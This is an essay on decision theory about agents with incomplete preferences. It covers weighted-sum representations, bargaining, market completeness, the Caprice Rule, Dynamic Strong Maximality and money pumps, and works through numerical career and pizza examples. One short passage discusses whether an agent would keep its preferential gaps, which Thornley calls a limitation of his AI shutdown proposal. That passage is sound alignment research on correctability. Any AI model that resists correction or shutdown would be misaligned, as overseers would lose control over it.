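The theorem holds however the parties reached an undominated policy. They may have signed a contract, or they may be two utility functions of one person who planned ahead. In either case, an observer who saw only that one decision problem could describe the policy as maximising a single utility function.

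### The weights behind the pizza contract

In the pizza example with two offers, the randomised contract maximises John's utility plus twice David's. Mushroom scores 4 on this sum, while pepperoni and anchovy both score 7. The pair never end with mushroom under the contract, so it always scores 7, the highest possible score. The veto rule averages 6.625 because it sometimes leaves them with mushroom.

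Other weights favour other rankings. The next table shows what happens if the pair follow each ranking consistently.

| David's weight if John's is 1 | Ranking of the three toppings, best first | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | 2.875 | 1.25 |
| Between 1/2 and 2 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Below 1/2 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | 2 | 2.625 |

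Under the veto rule, David expects 2.375 and John 1.875. John therefore rejects the first ranking and David rejects the other two, so no single strict ranking is acceptable to both. The only undominated policies that both would accept mix the first two rankings, and these maximise the weighted sum only if David's weight is exactly 2. For example, drawing the first ranking with probability 2/5 and the second with probability 3/5 gives David 2.5 and John 2, the same as the contract in the previous section.

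David's weight of 2 depends on the scale used for his utilities, so it doesn't mean that he matters twice as much as John. If we doubled all of David's utilities, his preferences would stay the same and his weight would fall to 1. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth objects that a person's utilities have no fixed zero or unit, so an instruction to maximise the total is meaningless until someone chooses a scale. Soares agrees that the parties need more than their utility functions to decide how to combine them, such as information about what each considers fair. He suggests that people dividing a gain might each expect a utility halfway between their best and worst deals.

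For John and David, the possible deals differ in the probability that David's promise takes effect. Both gain if it lies between 3/8 and 3/4, and at 9/16 each gets the midpoint of their range. Every deal between 3/8 and 3/4 has the same weights, and the same weighted sum even permits David's ranking in full, which John would refuse. A utility function can therefore describe the result of their bargain, but it doesn't determine which deal they choose or how they divide the gain.

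### The next decision may need different weights

The theorem gives weights for one decision problem at a time. It doesn't imply that the same parties will act on the same weights in the next problem.

Once John and David have seen their first pizza, the veto rule gives one of them his best result, so they will not sign a contract. If the pizza is mushroom, that result maximises a weighted sum only if David's weight is at most 1/2. If it is anchovy, his weight must be at least 2. Their utilities are the same in both cases, but no pair of weights works for both results.

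Whichever pizza comes first, the veto rule's result is undominated. But the two results together form a dominated plan, because both people gain from the contract if they sign it before they know which pizza they will get.

An undominated plan for several possible problems must use the same weights in all of them, because maximising a weighted sum of the parties' overall expected utilities requires maximising the same weighted sum in each problem. If John and David could sign one contract covering every future offer before they learned anything about their luck, they would act like one utility maximiser from then on. If they waited and signed a separate contract for each problem, they could take every gain available at each signing and still change their weights from one contract to the next.

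### Fair bargains and the independence axiom

Even parties who always plan ahead may use different weights in different problems, because what they consider a fair bargain may depend on their other prospects. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant uses this possibility to argue against the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms relatively uncontroversial and attributes much of the theory's structure to independence.

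In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. Without the possible job, they would choose Boston. But since Bob will probably get California, they agree to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come.

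Nash bargaining, a standard rule for fair division, can reproduce this pattern. The parties choose the policy that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. *Unpacking geometric rationality* says that Garrabrant considers this rule very fair and interprets it as maximising the geometric mean of people's expected utilities when you don't know which of them you will be. The utilities below are invented, and both people get zero if they fail to agree.

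| Person | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Without the job, Boston's product is 8 and Atlanta's is 3, so they choose Boston. With the job possible, planning to move to Boston if the job falls through gives Alice 2 and Bob 8, for a product of 16. Planning to move to Atlanta instead gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 7.4, for a product of 16.28, so they choose Atlanta. This switch violates Independence, because the possible job only mixes both options with the same 80% chance of California.

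Each choice still maximises a weighted sum. Nash bargaining implicitly weights people in inverse proportion to their gains. In the problem without the job, Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 4, so her weight is twice his. In the problem with the job, they get 2.2 and 7.4, so her weight is nearly 3.4 times his. Alice gains one unit and Bob loses three when they move from Boston to Atlanta, so the move raises the weighted sum when her weight is more than three times his.

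The usual objection is that someone could take money from the couple. Once the job falls through, a stranger could offer to change their destination from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they bargained again from scratch, they would accept, even though they could have planned to move to Boston for nothing. Garrabrant replies that they will refuse if they keep to their original plan. Bob agreed to Atlanta because his prospects in California were so good, and he doesn't think the agreement stops applying just because he was unlucky.

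The couple could do still better if Bob could compensate Alice with money, but Garrabrant assumes that efficient compensation is impossible. We could also preserve independence by treating "Atlanta after the job fell through" and "Atlanta with no job in prospect" as different outcomes. A utility function could then rank Atlanta above Boston in one case and below it in the other. But it would be less useful for predicting what the couple would do in a new problem, since we would need to know how they had reached that problem.

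Garrabrant's example is compatible with the weighted-sum theorem, because once the couple have agreed on a plan, one set of weights fits everything they do under it. The example shows that a group can avoid dominated policies in every problem it plans for without having one utility function that applies to all those problems. Harsanyi's theorem gives such a function only if the group obeys independence, which a couple who bargain fairly may have reason to reject.

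### Complete markets and the weight of wealth

An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no feasible allocation dominates it. Bisin shows that if the set of achievable utilities is convex, every Pareto efficient allocation maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. Economists associate this result with Takashi Negishi.

A competitive equilibrium, in which everyone buys the best goods they can afford and supply meets demand, is efficient if there is a market for every good. If some other allocation were better for one trader and no worse for the rest, then at market prices it would cost that trader more than their wealth, since they would otherwise have bought it, and each of the others at least their wealth. The allocation would then cost more than all the goods in the economy are worth, so it would not be feasible.

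A complete market therefore maximises a weighted sum of its traders' utilities, with weights that depend on what the traders own at the start. Suppose Alice and Bob trade their peppers and mushrooms at competitive prices. There are again 60 of each, and both traders have the logarithmic utilities from Soares's dialogue.

| Starting goods | Alice's final goods | Bob's final goods | Price of a mushroom | Alice's weight : Bob's |
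|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of each for both | 40 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 40 mushrooms | 1 pepper | 1 : 1 |
| 40 of each for Alice, 20 for Bob | 48 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 12 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 0.8 peppers | 2 : 1 |

A trader's weight is inversely proportional to the utility they would gain from a little extra wealth. With these utilities, someone with twice as much wealth gains half as much utility from a little more, so weight is proportional to wealth. Bisin's notes also prove that any efficient allocation that gives everyone some of each good can be an equilibrium after suitable transfers of the starting goods. The same traders can therefore maximise many different utility functions as a group, depending on who owns what at the start.

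Time and uncertainty do not change this conclusion if traders can make every deal in advance. *General equilibrium with incomplete markets* (Magill and Quinzii, 2023) describes Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's model, in which people trade contracts at the start for the delivery of each good in each possible contingency. Like John and David's contract covering every future offer, these trades fix one set of weights for all contingencies.

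Arrow showed that traders can reach the same result with fewer markets by buying securities that pay out in particular contingencies and then trading goods as events unfold. This works only if the securities cover every contingency and traders correctly foresee the later prices.

### When some contracts are missing

Real markets do not offer a security for every contingency. Suppose next year's harvest may be good or bad, and the only security is a bond that pays the same in both cases. Traders can save for next year, but they can't buy extra income that arrives only if the harvest is bad. A market is complete when traders can arrange any pattern of income across contingencies. This requires as many independent securities as contingencies.

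Magill and Quinzii report that when markets are incomplete, competitive trade fails to reach a Pareto efficient allocation for almost all starting endowments. Exceptions include the economies in a standard asset pricing model where bonds and shares are enough for efficiency. Usually, everyone could gain from some further contract, so the market's result doesn't maximise any weighted sum of the traders' utilities with positive weights.

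That comparison may seem unfair, since it judges the market against contracts that do not exist, so economists also ask whether a planner could do better using only the existing securities. The planner may change people's savings and investments at the start but must leave later trade to the market. In *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1985) proved that an arbitrarily small reallocation of existing assets can typically make everyone better off once the prices of goods adjust.

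An example from Magill and Quinzii shows how this can happen. Everyone has the same savings, which firms will use as capital, and faces the same risk, which no one can insure against, of being able to supply little labour next year. The planner makes everyone save slightly less. This has almost no direct effect on their welfare, because they had already chosen the best amount to save at the expected prices. But with less capital, wages fall and the return on capital rises. Income shifts from labour, which is risky, to savings, which pay everyone the same.

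For example, suppose people supply either 0.5 or 1.5 units of labour, with equal probability. The planner's change lowers the wage per unit by 2 cents and raises everyone's capital income by 2 cents through a higher return on savings. An unlucky worker, who supplies 0.5 units, loses 1 cent in wages and so gains 1 cent overall, while a lucky worker, who supplies 1.5 units, loses 3 cents in wages and so loses 1 cent overall. The price changes therefore act as a small insurance policy, which everyone wants before they know whether they will be lucky.

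No individual saver can produce this gain, because one person's savings have almost no effect on wages. Even when nobody wants to make another trade at the market's prices, the market can still miss an improvement that requires many people to act together. So when Wentworth and Lorell infer a utility function from the absence of missed gains, they need traders who can sign any contract that would benefit them, including contracts that bind large groups.

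### "Why ain't you rich yet?"

Wentworth and Lorell use their result to challenge economists. They observe that most economists deny that real markets have a "representative agent", meaning a single utility maximiser whose preferences summarise those of the whole market. If the economists are right, *Why Not Subagents?* argues, traders are missing contracts that would benefit all of them. Someone could arrange those contracts and take a share of the gains, so Wentworth and Lorell ask economists why they aren't rich yet. If the economists are wrong, Wentworth and Lorell ask them for the market's utility function. They expect that most of the work of arranging the contracts would be designing ones with obvious benefits and marketing them to ordinary people.

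A commenter under the post replied that economists use "representative agent" more narrowly. He was 90% sure that it means an agent whose preferences resemble those of a typical individual, and that the term does not cover whether a market has complete preferences at all. He and a colleague, Ryan Kidd, had searched the economics literature for a general proof that markets lack a utility function and had not found one. The closest result showed only that a market's utility function could not take a certain restricted form. His only other evidence was a Wikipedia page and an answer from ChatGPT, so his support for the claim was fairly thin.

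But Wentworth's earlier usage also counts against the challenge. In *Why Subagents?*, he used the economists' phrase "nonexistence of a representative agent" for the fact that a market's choices depend on how its traders' wealth is distributed. This can be true even of a market that misses no gains. Alice and Bob trade until neither can gain without the other losing, and their market maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Yet the price of mushrooms is different when Alice has twice Bob's wealth than when their wealth is equal, although the total stock of goods is the same. An economist can therefore deny that this market has a representative agent, in Wentworth's earlier sense, without claiming that anyone could make money by arranging a contract.

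The challenge is stronger against economists who believe that markets are incomplete, because they do claim that traders are missing gains. In the savings example, though, an entrepreneur would have to persuade a large part of the population to save less. Anyone who refused would still benefit from the change in wages and returns, so the entrepreneur would find it hard to charge people for taking part.

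## Choosing a career with trades ahead: whether a planning agent needs the precommitment

John and David needed a contract because neither could rely on the other to give way. A single person with incomplete preferences can look ahead, plan for all the coming offers and carry out the plan. If that is enough to avoid dominated results, a precommitment adds little.

We can test this on the career choice. Call the accounting job A, the same job with slightly better pay A+, and the musician's career B. The agent starts with A and knows in advance that it may swap A for B and, if it does, may then swap B for A+.

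Thornley models such an agent with imprecise exchange rates. Each career has a score for love and a score for money, but the agent has no exact rate for trading one against the other. The weight on love can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remaining weight on money. The agent likes one career at least as much as another if the first career's weighted score is at least as high at both ends of this range.

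| Career | Love | Money | Money-leaning score (0.4 love, 0.6 money) | Love-leaning score (0.6 love, 0.4 money) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The agent prefers A+ to A because A+ scores higher in both of the last two columns. It has a preferential gap between B and each accounting job. The two columns play the same role as the security and music functions in the earlier career example.

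### The Caprice Rule

The agent has three plans. It can keep A, swap A for B and stop, or make both swaps and end with A+. Under the veto rule, it refuses the first swap and ends with A.

Thornley instead proposes the Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions. Under this rule, the agent discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good on each of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It may then choose freely among the remaining sequences. Here the agent discards the plan of keeping A, because making both swaps gives it A+. It must make the first swap, but it can then stay with B or move to A+.

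The rule also works in the money pump where the agent starts with A+ and can swap it for B, then B for A. The agent discards the plan that ends with A, so if it swaps A+ for B, it must refuse the second swap, although it would have no preference between A and B if it met them for the first time. In general, the agent never settles on an option if it prefers something it turned down earlier or could still get later.

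The agent's preferences are still incomplete. Suppose we add B+, the musician's career with one more point of money, to a choice between A+ and B. The agent discards B but may still choose either A+ or B+. If it were indifferent between A+ and B, it would have to choose B+. Thornley gives another example, in which the agent swaps A for B, swaps back, and then refuses to swap A for B+. A utility maximiser willing to trade A and B in both directions must rank them equally, so it would accept B+.

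### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), gives the same results for these careers but also covers agents whose preferences are not transitive. It builds on Richard Bradley's rule for single choices. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that an agent whose preferences may have gaps need not have transitive preferences either. Its preferences need only be Suzumura consistent, meaning that they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it.

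Under Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates any option if it prefers another one available. It then eliminates any option that it likes exactly as much as one already eliminated. Suppose another firm offers an accounting job that the agent ranks equal to A but has never compared with A+. In a choice among all three, the agent eliminates A because it prefers A+, then eliminates the other firm's job because it ranks that job equal to A. A rule with only the first step would have kept that job. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent.

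In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach. Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) allows a plan if it passes Strong Maximality among the plans now available and if no plan the agent strictly prefers to it was available earlier. The second condition only breaks ties among plans that are already acceptable, so DSM never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

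### Three ways of carrying out a plan

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat its own future choices, so Petersen examines three approaches: naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. For each, he asks whether the agent is "opportunistic", meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

#### Naive choice

At each choice, a naive agent picks any plan that DSM allows and starts on it, even if that means switching from its earlier plan. By Petersen's Proposition 2, if the agent knows what offers will come, a plan it accepts now will remain acceptable, and a plan it accepts later would also have been acceptable at the start. The agent can therefore reach every undominated result and no others.

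When preferences are transitive, the proof uses the fact that the agent's choices make some plans unavailable but never add new ones. If no plan was better than the agent's plan at the start, no remaining plan can be better later. In the other direction, DSM requires the agent to take earlier plans into account, so it doesn't accept a plan that it could originally have improved on.

Proposition 3 extends this to uncertain offers, provided that the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Suppose a plan includes a response to an event with probability e, and another response would score higher on every utility function. Switching to that response raises the whole plan's expected score on each function by e times the improvement, so the original plan was already dominated at the start. This reasoning would fail if the switch changed e.

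#### Sophisticated choice

A sophisticated agent first predicts what it will do at the last choice, then uses that prediction to make the earlier choices. This standard method fails when the agent has no preference at the last choice, because it can't predict which option it will take. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed solving a separate version of the problem for each option the agent might choose at that point, then comparing the solutions.

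In the career problem, one version assumes that the agent will stay with B. The agent then starts by choosing between A and B, and may choose either. The other version assumes that the agent will take A+, so it prefers swapping to keeping A. When the agent compares all three possible results, it rules out A because it prefers A+.

According to Proposition 4, an agent that combines splitting with Strong Maximality can still fail to be opportunistic. Petersen explains that an agent working backwards compares options locally, which can give the wrong answer for the whole problem. If only A and B are available, the agent may choose either. If A+ is also available, it may choose B but not A. So the agent can go wrong if it compares A and B without considering A+.

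DSM repairs this by taking into account plans that were available earlier. By Proposition 5, a sophisticated agent using DSM and splitting reaches an undominated result when it knows what offers will come. Proposition 6 extends this to uncertainty, even where the chance of an event depends on what the agent will do afterwards. For example, someone might make an offer only if they expect the agent to respond in a certain way. A sophisticated agent predicts its own response first, so it can assign the offer the right probability. The guarantee covers only plans that the agent would carry out.

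#### Resolute choice

A resolute agent picks its favourite plan at the start and follows it to the end. The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced this approach in 1990. If the plan is undominated, the agent gets an undominated result. Petersen gives no formal proof of this because it follows almost directly from the definition.

The usual objection is that the agent may later want to abandon the plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) calls this a fundamental problem of psychological feasibility. The paper treats the agent at different times as separate selves. Sophisticated choice is credible because no later self has a reason to deviate, but resolute choice requires the selves to cooperate.

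Thornley points out that this problem is much less serious for an agent with preferential gaps. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X may have to act against a strict preference to avoid going round the cycle. An agent with preferential gaps that has swapped A+ for B only has to refuse A, and it has no preference between A and B, so its plan can serve as a tiebreaker. It never expects to want to break its plan, which is the usual reason people bind themselves.

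### An offer that may not come

John Wentworth objects that the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know which trades will be available. An agent can think about the future without knowing this. When John and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they do not know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Wentworth suspects that the rule relies on the simplicity of small decision trees, although he grants that adding chance events to the tree could represent uncertainty about future trades.

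Thornley replies with an example in which an agent that swaps A for B then has a 50% chance of being offered A+. Let r be the probability that the agent takes A+ if offered. Swapping then means choosing a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5r and B with probability 1 − 0.5r. The agent compares this lottery with A. If it prefers one, it chooses that one, and if it prefers neither, it can choose either without following a dominated plan.

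In Thornley's numerical example, r is 0.2, so the lottery gives A+ with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Its expected scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money. (Thornley's comment gives the money score as 0.11 by mistake.) The lottery's money-leaning score is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 4.26, compared with 6 for A, and its love-leaning score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 5.84, compared with 4 for A. Since A scores higher on one and the lottery on the other, the agent has a gap between them.

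The gap remains if the agent would always take A+. The lottery is then an even chance of A+ or B, with a money-leaning score of 5.3 and a love-leaning score of 5.2. But the gap disappears if the offer is likely enough. If the offer comes with probability p, swapping and always taking A+ has a money-leaning score of 4 + 2.6p and a love-leaning score of 6 − 1.6p. The love-leaning score is always above A's, and the money-leaning score is above A's if p is greater than 10/13, or about 77%.

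A precommitment to make both swaps whenever possible would lead to the same lottery. The agent prefers this precommitment to keeping A only if p is above 10/13, and in that case the Caprice Rule already requires it to swap. The agent doesn't know which trades will come, as Wentworth rightly says, but it only needs to know how likely they are. Petersen adds, in the comments under his article, that his proofs don't limit the number of choices or options in the tree.

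### Better in one state and incomparable in the other

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* thought that an agent with a 50% chance of being offered A+ should never keep A, and compared the two plans below.

| Plan | A+ is offered | A+ is not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | A | A |
| Swap, then take A+ if offered | A+ | B |

The agent does better by swapping if the offer comes, and has no preference between the results if it doesn't. The commenter argued that swapping therefore dominates keeping A.

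Thornley replied by distinguishing statewise dominance from statewise pseudodominance. One lottery statewise dominates another if the agent likes its outcome at least as much in every state and prefers it in at least one. Statewise pseudodominance has the same conditions, except that the agent may have a gap between the two outcomes in some states. Swapping pseudodominates keeping A but does not dominate it, because when A+ is not offered, the agent has a gap between the two outcomes, A and B.

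Thornley accepts that an agent should always prefer a lottery that statewise dominates another, since otherwise it chooses something worse for no benefit. He rejects the corresponding principle for pseudodominance, partly because the pseudodominated option may be better in some way the agent cares about. For example, if A+ is never offered, an agent that kept A has more money than one that swapped.

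His other reason is that pseudodominance can be cyclic. The table below shows four gambles on two equally likely states. A plus sign means one more point of money, and a minus sign means one less.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | Money-leaning score | Love-leaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | B | B | 4 | 6 |
| X | B− | A+ | 5 | 5 |
| Y | A | A | 6 | 4 |
| Z | A− | B+ | 5 | 5 |

W pseudodominates X because B is better than B− in state 1, and the agent has a gap between B and A+ in state 2. X pseudodominates Y because A+ is better than A in state 2, and there is a gap in state 1. Similarly, Y pseudodominates Z with a better outcome in state 1 and a gap in state 2, and Z pseudodominates W with a better outcome in state 2 and a gap in state 1. The table keeps the states fixed throughout, although the commenter suspected that Thornley had created the circle by matching them differently at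 each step.

An agent that always preferred the pseudodominating gamble would pay a little to move from X to W, from W to Z, from Z to Y, and from Y back to X. This cycle would expose it to a money pump that forces a loss, which is worse than the problem we started with. On the exchange-rate model, the agent has no such cycle, because X and Z tie and there is a preferential gap between every other pair.

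### Competitiveness

The commenter's intuition has support in the philosophical literature. Bales and colleagues call an action competitive if, in every state, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. Their Strong Competitiveness principle says that if some actions are competitive and others are not, the agent must choose a competitive one. In their motivating example, one option gives A+ in both of two states, and the other gives A in one state and B in the other. They think the agent must choose the guaranteed A+, although ordinary dominance reasoning doesn't settle the choice because the agent has a preferential gap between A+ and B.

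Strong Competitiveness would also rule out keeping A when there is a 50% chance of being offered A+. Keeping A is worse than swapping if the offer comes, so it is not competitive. Swapping is competitive whether the agent plans to take A+ if offered or to stay with B whatever happens.

This principle requires an agent offered the four gambles two at a time to choose W over X, X over Y, Y over Z and Z over W. If we offer all four at once, each is worse than another in some state, so none is competitive and the principle doesn't determine a choice. Bales and colleagues defend only a weaker principle, Competitiveness, under which an agent may choose any competitive action. This does not rule out keeping A.

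But even this weaker principle conflicts with the Caprice Rule when we apply the rule to expected scores. In a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B, and you then see someone add a dollar to the right-hand box. You have no preference between the contents of the boxes whichever way the coin landed, so Competitiveness lets you take the left one. If the dollar is worth one point of money, the left box has an expected score of 5 at both ends of the range. The right box has an expected score of 5.6 at the money-leaning end and 5.4 at the love-leaning end, so the Caprice Rule requires you to take it.

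Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also argue for taking the right box. They defend Stochastic Dominance, which requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer to the other's. The left box gives equal chances of A and B, and the right box gives equal chances of A+ and B+. On this principle, it doesn't matter that A and A+ occur in different states. Bales and colleagues reply that it does matter, because in each state you would have to give up one career to get the other, and a dollar may not settle that choice.

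### Gambles whose prizes the agent does not prefer

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* raises a different problem for agents that compare expected scores. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She doesn't prefer trading two marbles for four matchsticks to keeping what she has, nor does she prefer trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Someone offers to toss a coin to decide which trade she makes. On average, she would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. It seems she should take the gamble, but she doesn't prefer either of its possible results to what she has.

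The exchange-rate model has the same consequence for careers. Suppose a job teaching music scores 4.5 for both love and money. Its money-leaning and love-leaning scores are also both 4.5, so the agent has a gap between this job and each of A and B. But a coin toss between A and B scores 5 on both, so the agent prefers the toss to teaching.

Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance, from *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), rules this out. Under this principle, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The principle holds in every plausible theory of complete preferences, but Lederman proves that it conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes.

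Mira's case shows how the conflict arises. For the proof, suppose she is risk-neutral and values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick.

1. Roll a four-sided die that may win her four matchsticks, cost her four matchsticks, win her four marbles or cost her four marbles. By independence, she is indifferent between this roll and keeping what she has.
2. Improve the roll by giving her four marbles whenever she loses four matchsticks, and four matchsticks whenever she loses four marbles. She now prefers it to keeping what she has.
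3. Two of the four results now give her four marbles, together with an average loss of two matchsticks. The other two give her four matchsticks, together with an average loss of two marbles. Replacing each pair by its average turns the roll into the coin toss.

Independence therefore requires Mira to prefer the coin toss, and Negative Dominance forbids it. Lederman develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. He also uses the example to argue against Competitiveness. Suppose Mira can play one of two games on a coin toss. In the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The first game is worth nothing on average and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But if she has no preference between the two games' results on heads, or between their results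 on tails, Competitiveness allows her to choose the first.

These disputes affect which precommitments an agent would accept. Suppose an agent with the teaching job could bind itself to toss a coin between A and B. An agent that compares expected scores would want to, but one that obeys Negative Dominance would not. However, a precommitment that only moves probability from A to A+ is an improvement according to Stochastic Dominance, which Lederman proves is compatible with Negative Dominance. Either kind of agent would want that precommitment if its current plan left room for the improvement.

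### A first move that offers completion

The commenter proposed a test for such improvements. Before the agent can swap A for B, it chooses whether to keep its current way of making decisions or complete its preferences. If completing them is an improvement, someone could charge the agent for the chance to do so.

Suppose the agent is offered A+ half the time after it swaps A for B. Suppose also that, without a precommitment, it keeps A with probability 0.2 and takes A+ half the time it is offered. It therefore swaps with probability 0.8, is offered A+ with probability 0.4, and ends with A+ with probability 0.2. It could instead precommit to always swapping A for B, and to taking A+ with probability 0.8 if offered.

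| Agent's policy | A | A+ | B | Money-leaning score | Love-leaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precommitment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.92 | 5.28 |
| Precommitment | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.04 | 5.36 |

The precommitment leaves the chance of B unchanged and replaces every remaining A with A+, much as the pizza contract kept the chance of anchovy constant and replaced mushroom with pepperoni. The agent prefers to precommit and would pay a small fee to do so.

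The commenter later withdrew the argument because he concluded that an agent following the Caprice Rule never keeps A in the original problem. He is right if A+ is certain to be offered. But if the offer comes only half the time, the rule allows the agent to keep A, so the test is still worth applying.

The following argument is not from the exchange. Let k be the probability that the agent keeps A, and r the probability that it takes A+ when offered. If the offer comes with probability p, the agent ends with B with probability (1 − k)(1 − pr). If k is above 0 and r is below 1, the agent can swap slightly more often, which lowers k, and raise r just enough to keep the chance of B the same. All the probability taken from A then goes to A+, so the original mixture was dominated. An agent with an undominated mixture that sometimes keeps A must therefore always take A+ when offered.

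This matters because each of the three plans can be undominated even when a random mixture of them is dominated. When p is one half, the plans have the following scores.

| Plan | Money-leaning score | Love-leaning score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 6 | 4 |
| Swap and take A+ if offered | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Swap and stay with B | 4 | 6 |

No plan beats another on both scores, so the Caprice Rule lets the agent choose any of them. But if it chooses them at random with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, it gets the dominated mixture from the test. It does better if it never chooses the plan that keeps A, and chooses the other two with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

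In the comments under his article, Petersen asked for an example of a precommitment that an agent would strictly prefer to following DSM. This is one, if the agent knows the odds of its own random choices and cannot choose those odds as part of its plan. If it can choose them, the Caprice Rule will discard the dominated mixture, and the precommitment will offer no further gain. The agent also doesn't need to bind itself, because it can pick one of the two better plans at random and start following it, and neither plan ever requires it to act against a preference.

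The weighted-sum theorem implies that an agent choosing among random mixtures in this way will act on some weighted sum of its two scores. Its preferences can still be incomplete, because the gap lets it choose a mixture that fits different weights.

### Whether the agent would accept or refuse

Suppose again that A+ is certain to be offered. If the agent completes its preferences, it will end up with whichever of A+ and B it then ranks higher. But it may already choose either under the Caprice Rule. If completing its preferences requires giving something up, it will refuse, because it can get the same careers without doing so.

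But the agent has no reason to refuse to complete its preferences if doing so is free, and a small payment would persuade it. Suppose someone offers it a dollar to adopt whichever completion it likes. Ending with A+ alone is worse than ending with A+ and a dollar, and ending with B alone is worse than ending with B and a dollar, so the Caprice Rule would require the agent to accept. If the dollar came only with the completion that ranks A+ above B, the agent could still refuse and choose B, because it has a preferential gap between B and A+ with a dollar.

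Thornley concedes that such an agent may have no reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences. It would resist having a strict preference reversed, because it would then choose something it now considers worse, but filling a gap would not lead it to do that. He calls this a serious limitation of his shutdown proposal.

The philosopher Tim L. Williamson argues that a planning agent would often prefer to keep the gaps in its preferences. As Thornley describes the argument, filling a gap also changes how the agent chooses between other options, and some of those choices may look bad by its present preferences.

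This example, which is not Williamson's, shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent fills its gap between A and B by giving love a weight of 0.1 and money a weight of 0.9. It then ranks A+ first, A second and B third, which is consistent with its existing preference for A+ over A. Later, someone offers it a well-paid musical career that scores 10 for love and 4 for money. By its original preferences, this career is better than A, with a money-leaning score of 6.4 and a love-leaning score of 7.6. With the new weights, it scores only 4.6 while A scores 9, so the agent would keep A and turn down a career it originally preferred.

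An agent that expected such an offer would refuse this way of filling the gap, even for a small payment. But it could give love a weight of 0.5 instead. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 keeps all of the agent's original preferences, so it would never act against them. Thornley says that the short version of Williamson's argument did not convince him, though he had not yet read the longer one. To establish that the agent would refuse every completion, Williamson would have to show that something is wrong with the ones that preserve all its existing preferences, including those over careers and lotteries it has not yet encountered.

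## A short-sighted agent whose preferences a designer sets in advance

An agent that plans can avoid dominated results without filling its preferential gaps, so the argument for precommitment should be stronger for an agent that can't plan. Wentworth and Lorell used such an agent to explain the short-sighted trading in their pizza example. The agent answers each offer as it comes, and a designer who knows roughly what offers to expect sets its preferences beforehand. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network through repeated small adjustments that improve its score, might set the preferences instead of a designer.

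### Seeing the trades or missing them

Thornley replies in the comments that an agent has no reason to fill its gaps, whether or not it sees the coming trades. If an agent with accounting job A sees that the musician's career B leads to the better-paid A+, it can follow the Caprice Rule and accept B. If it doesn't see this, it may keep A and miss A+ without knowing it. Thornley doubts that this counts as a dominated policy, and compares it to not buying a lottery ticket that you didn't know would win. Even if it does count, a loss that the agent doesn't notice can't prompt it to change its preferences. The same is true of an agent that plans using a faulty model and overlooks some of the offers.

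A commenter pointed out that this reasoning isn't specific to preferential gaps. A short-sighted agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay to go round the cycle indefinitely, satisfying a preference at every step, and it seems to have no reason to want to change. The commenter expected capable agents not to behave like this because something outside them, such as a selection process, would have penalised their losses.

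An agent falls between Thornley's two cases if it knows that it often misses opportunities but not which ones. If it can estimate how likely those opportunities are, it can treat them as uncertain offers and plan for them. Otherwise, it can't tell which completion would help.

### Two money pumps that cancel out

Thornley also argues that a designer with foresight may have nothing to gain by filling a gap. In his example, the agent will face one of two money pumps with equal probability, and it can't tell which. Both begin with a choice between A and B. In the first, an agent that chooses B can then swap it for A+. In the second, an agent that chooses A can then swap it for B+, the musician's career with slightly better pay.

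Let p be the probability that the agent chooses A. It gets a dominated result if it chooses A in the first pump, where it could have had A+, or B in the second, where it could have had B+. The total probability of a dominated result is therefore 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for any p, so the designer could not change it by making the agent always choose A or always choose B.

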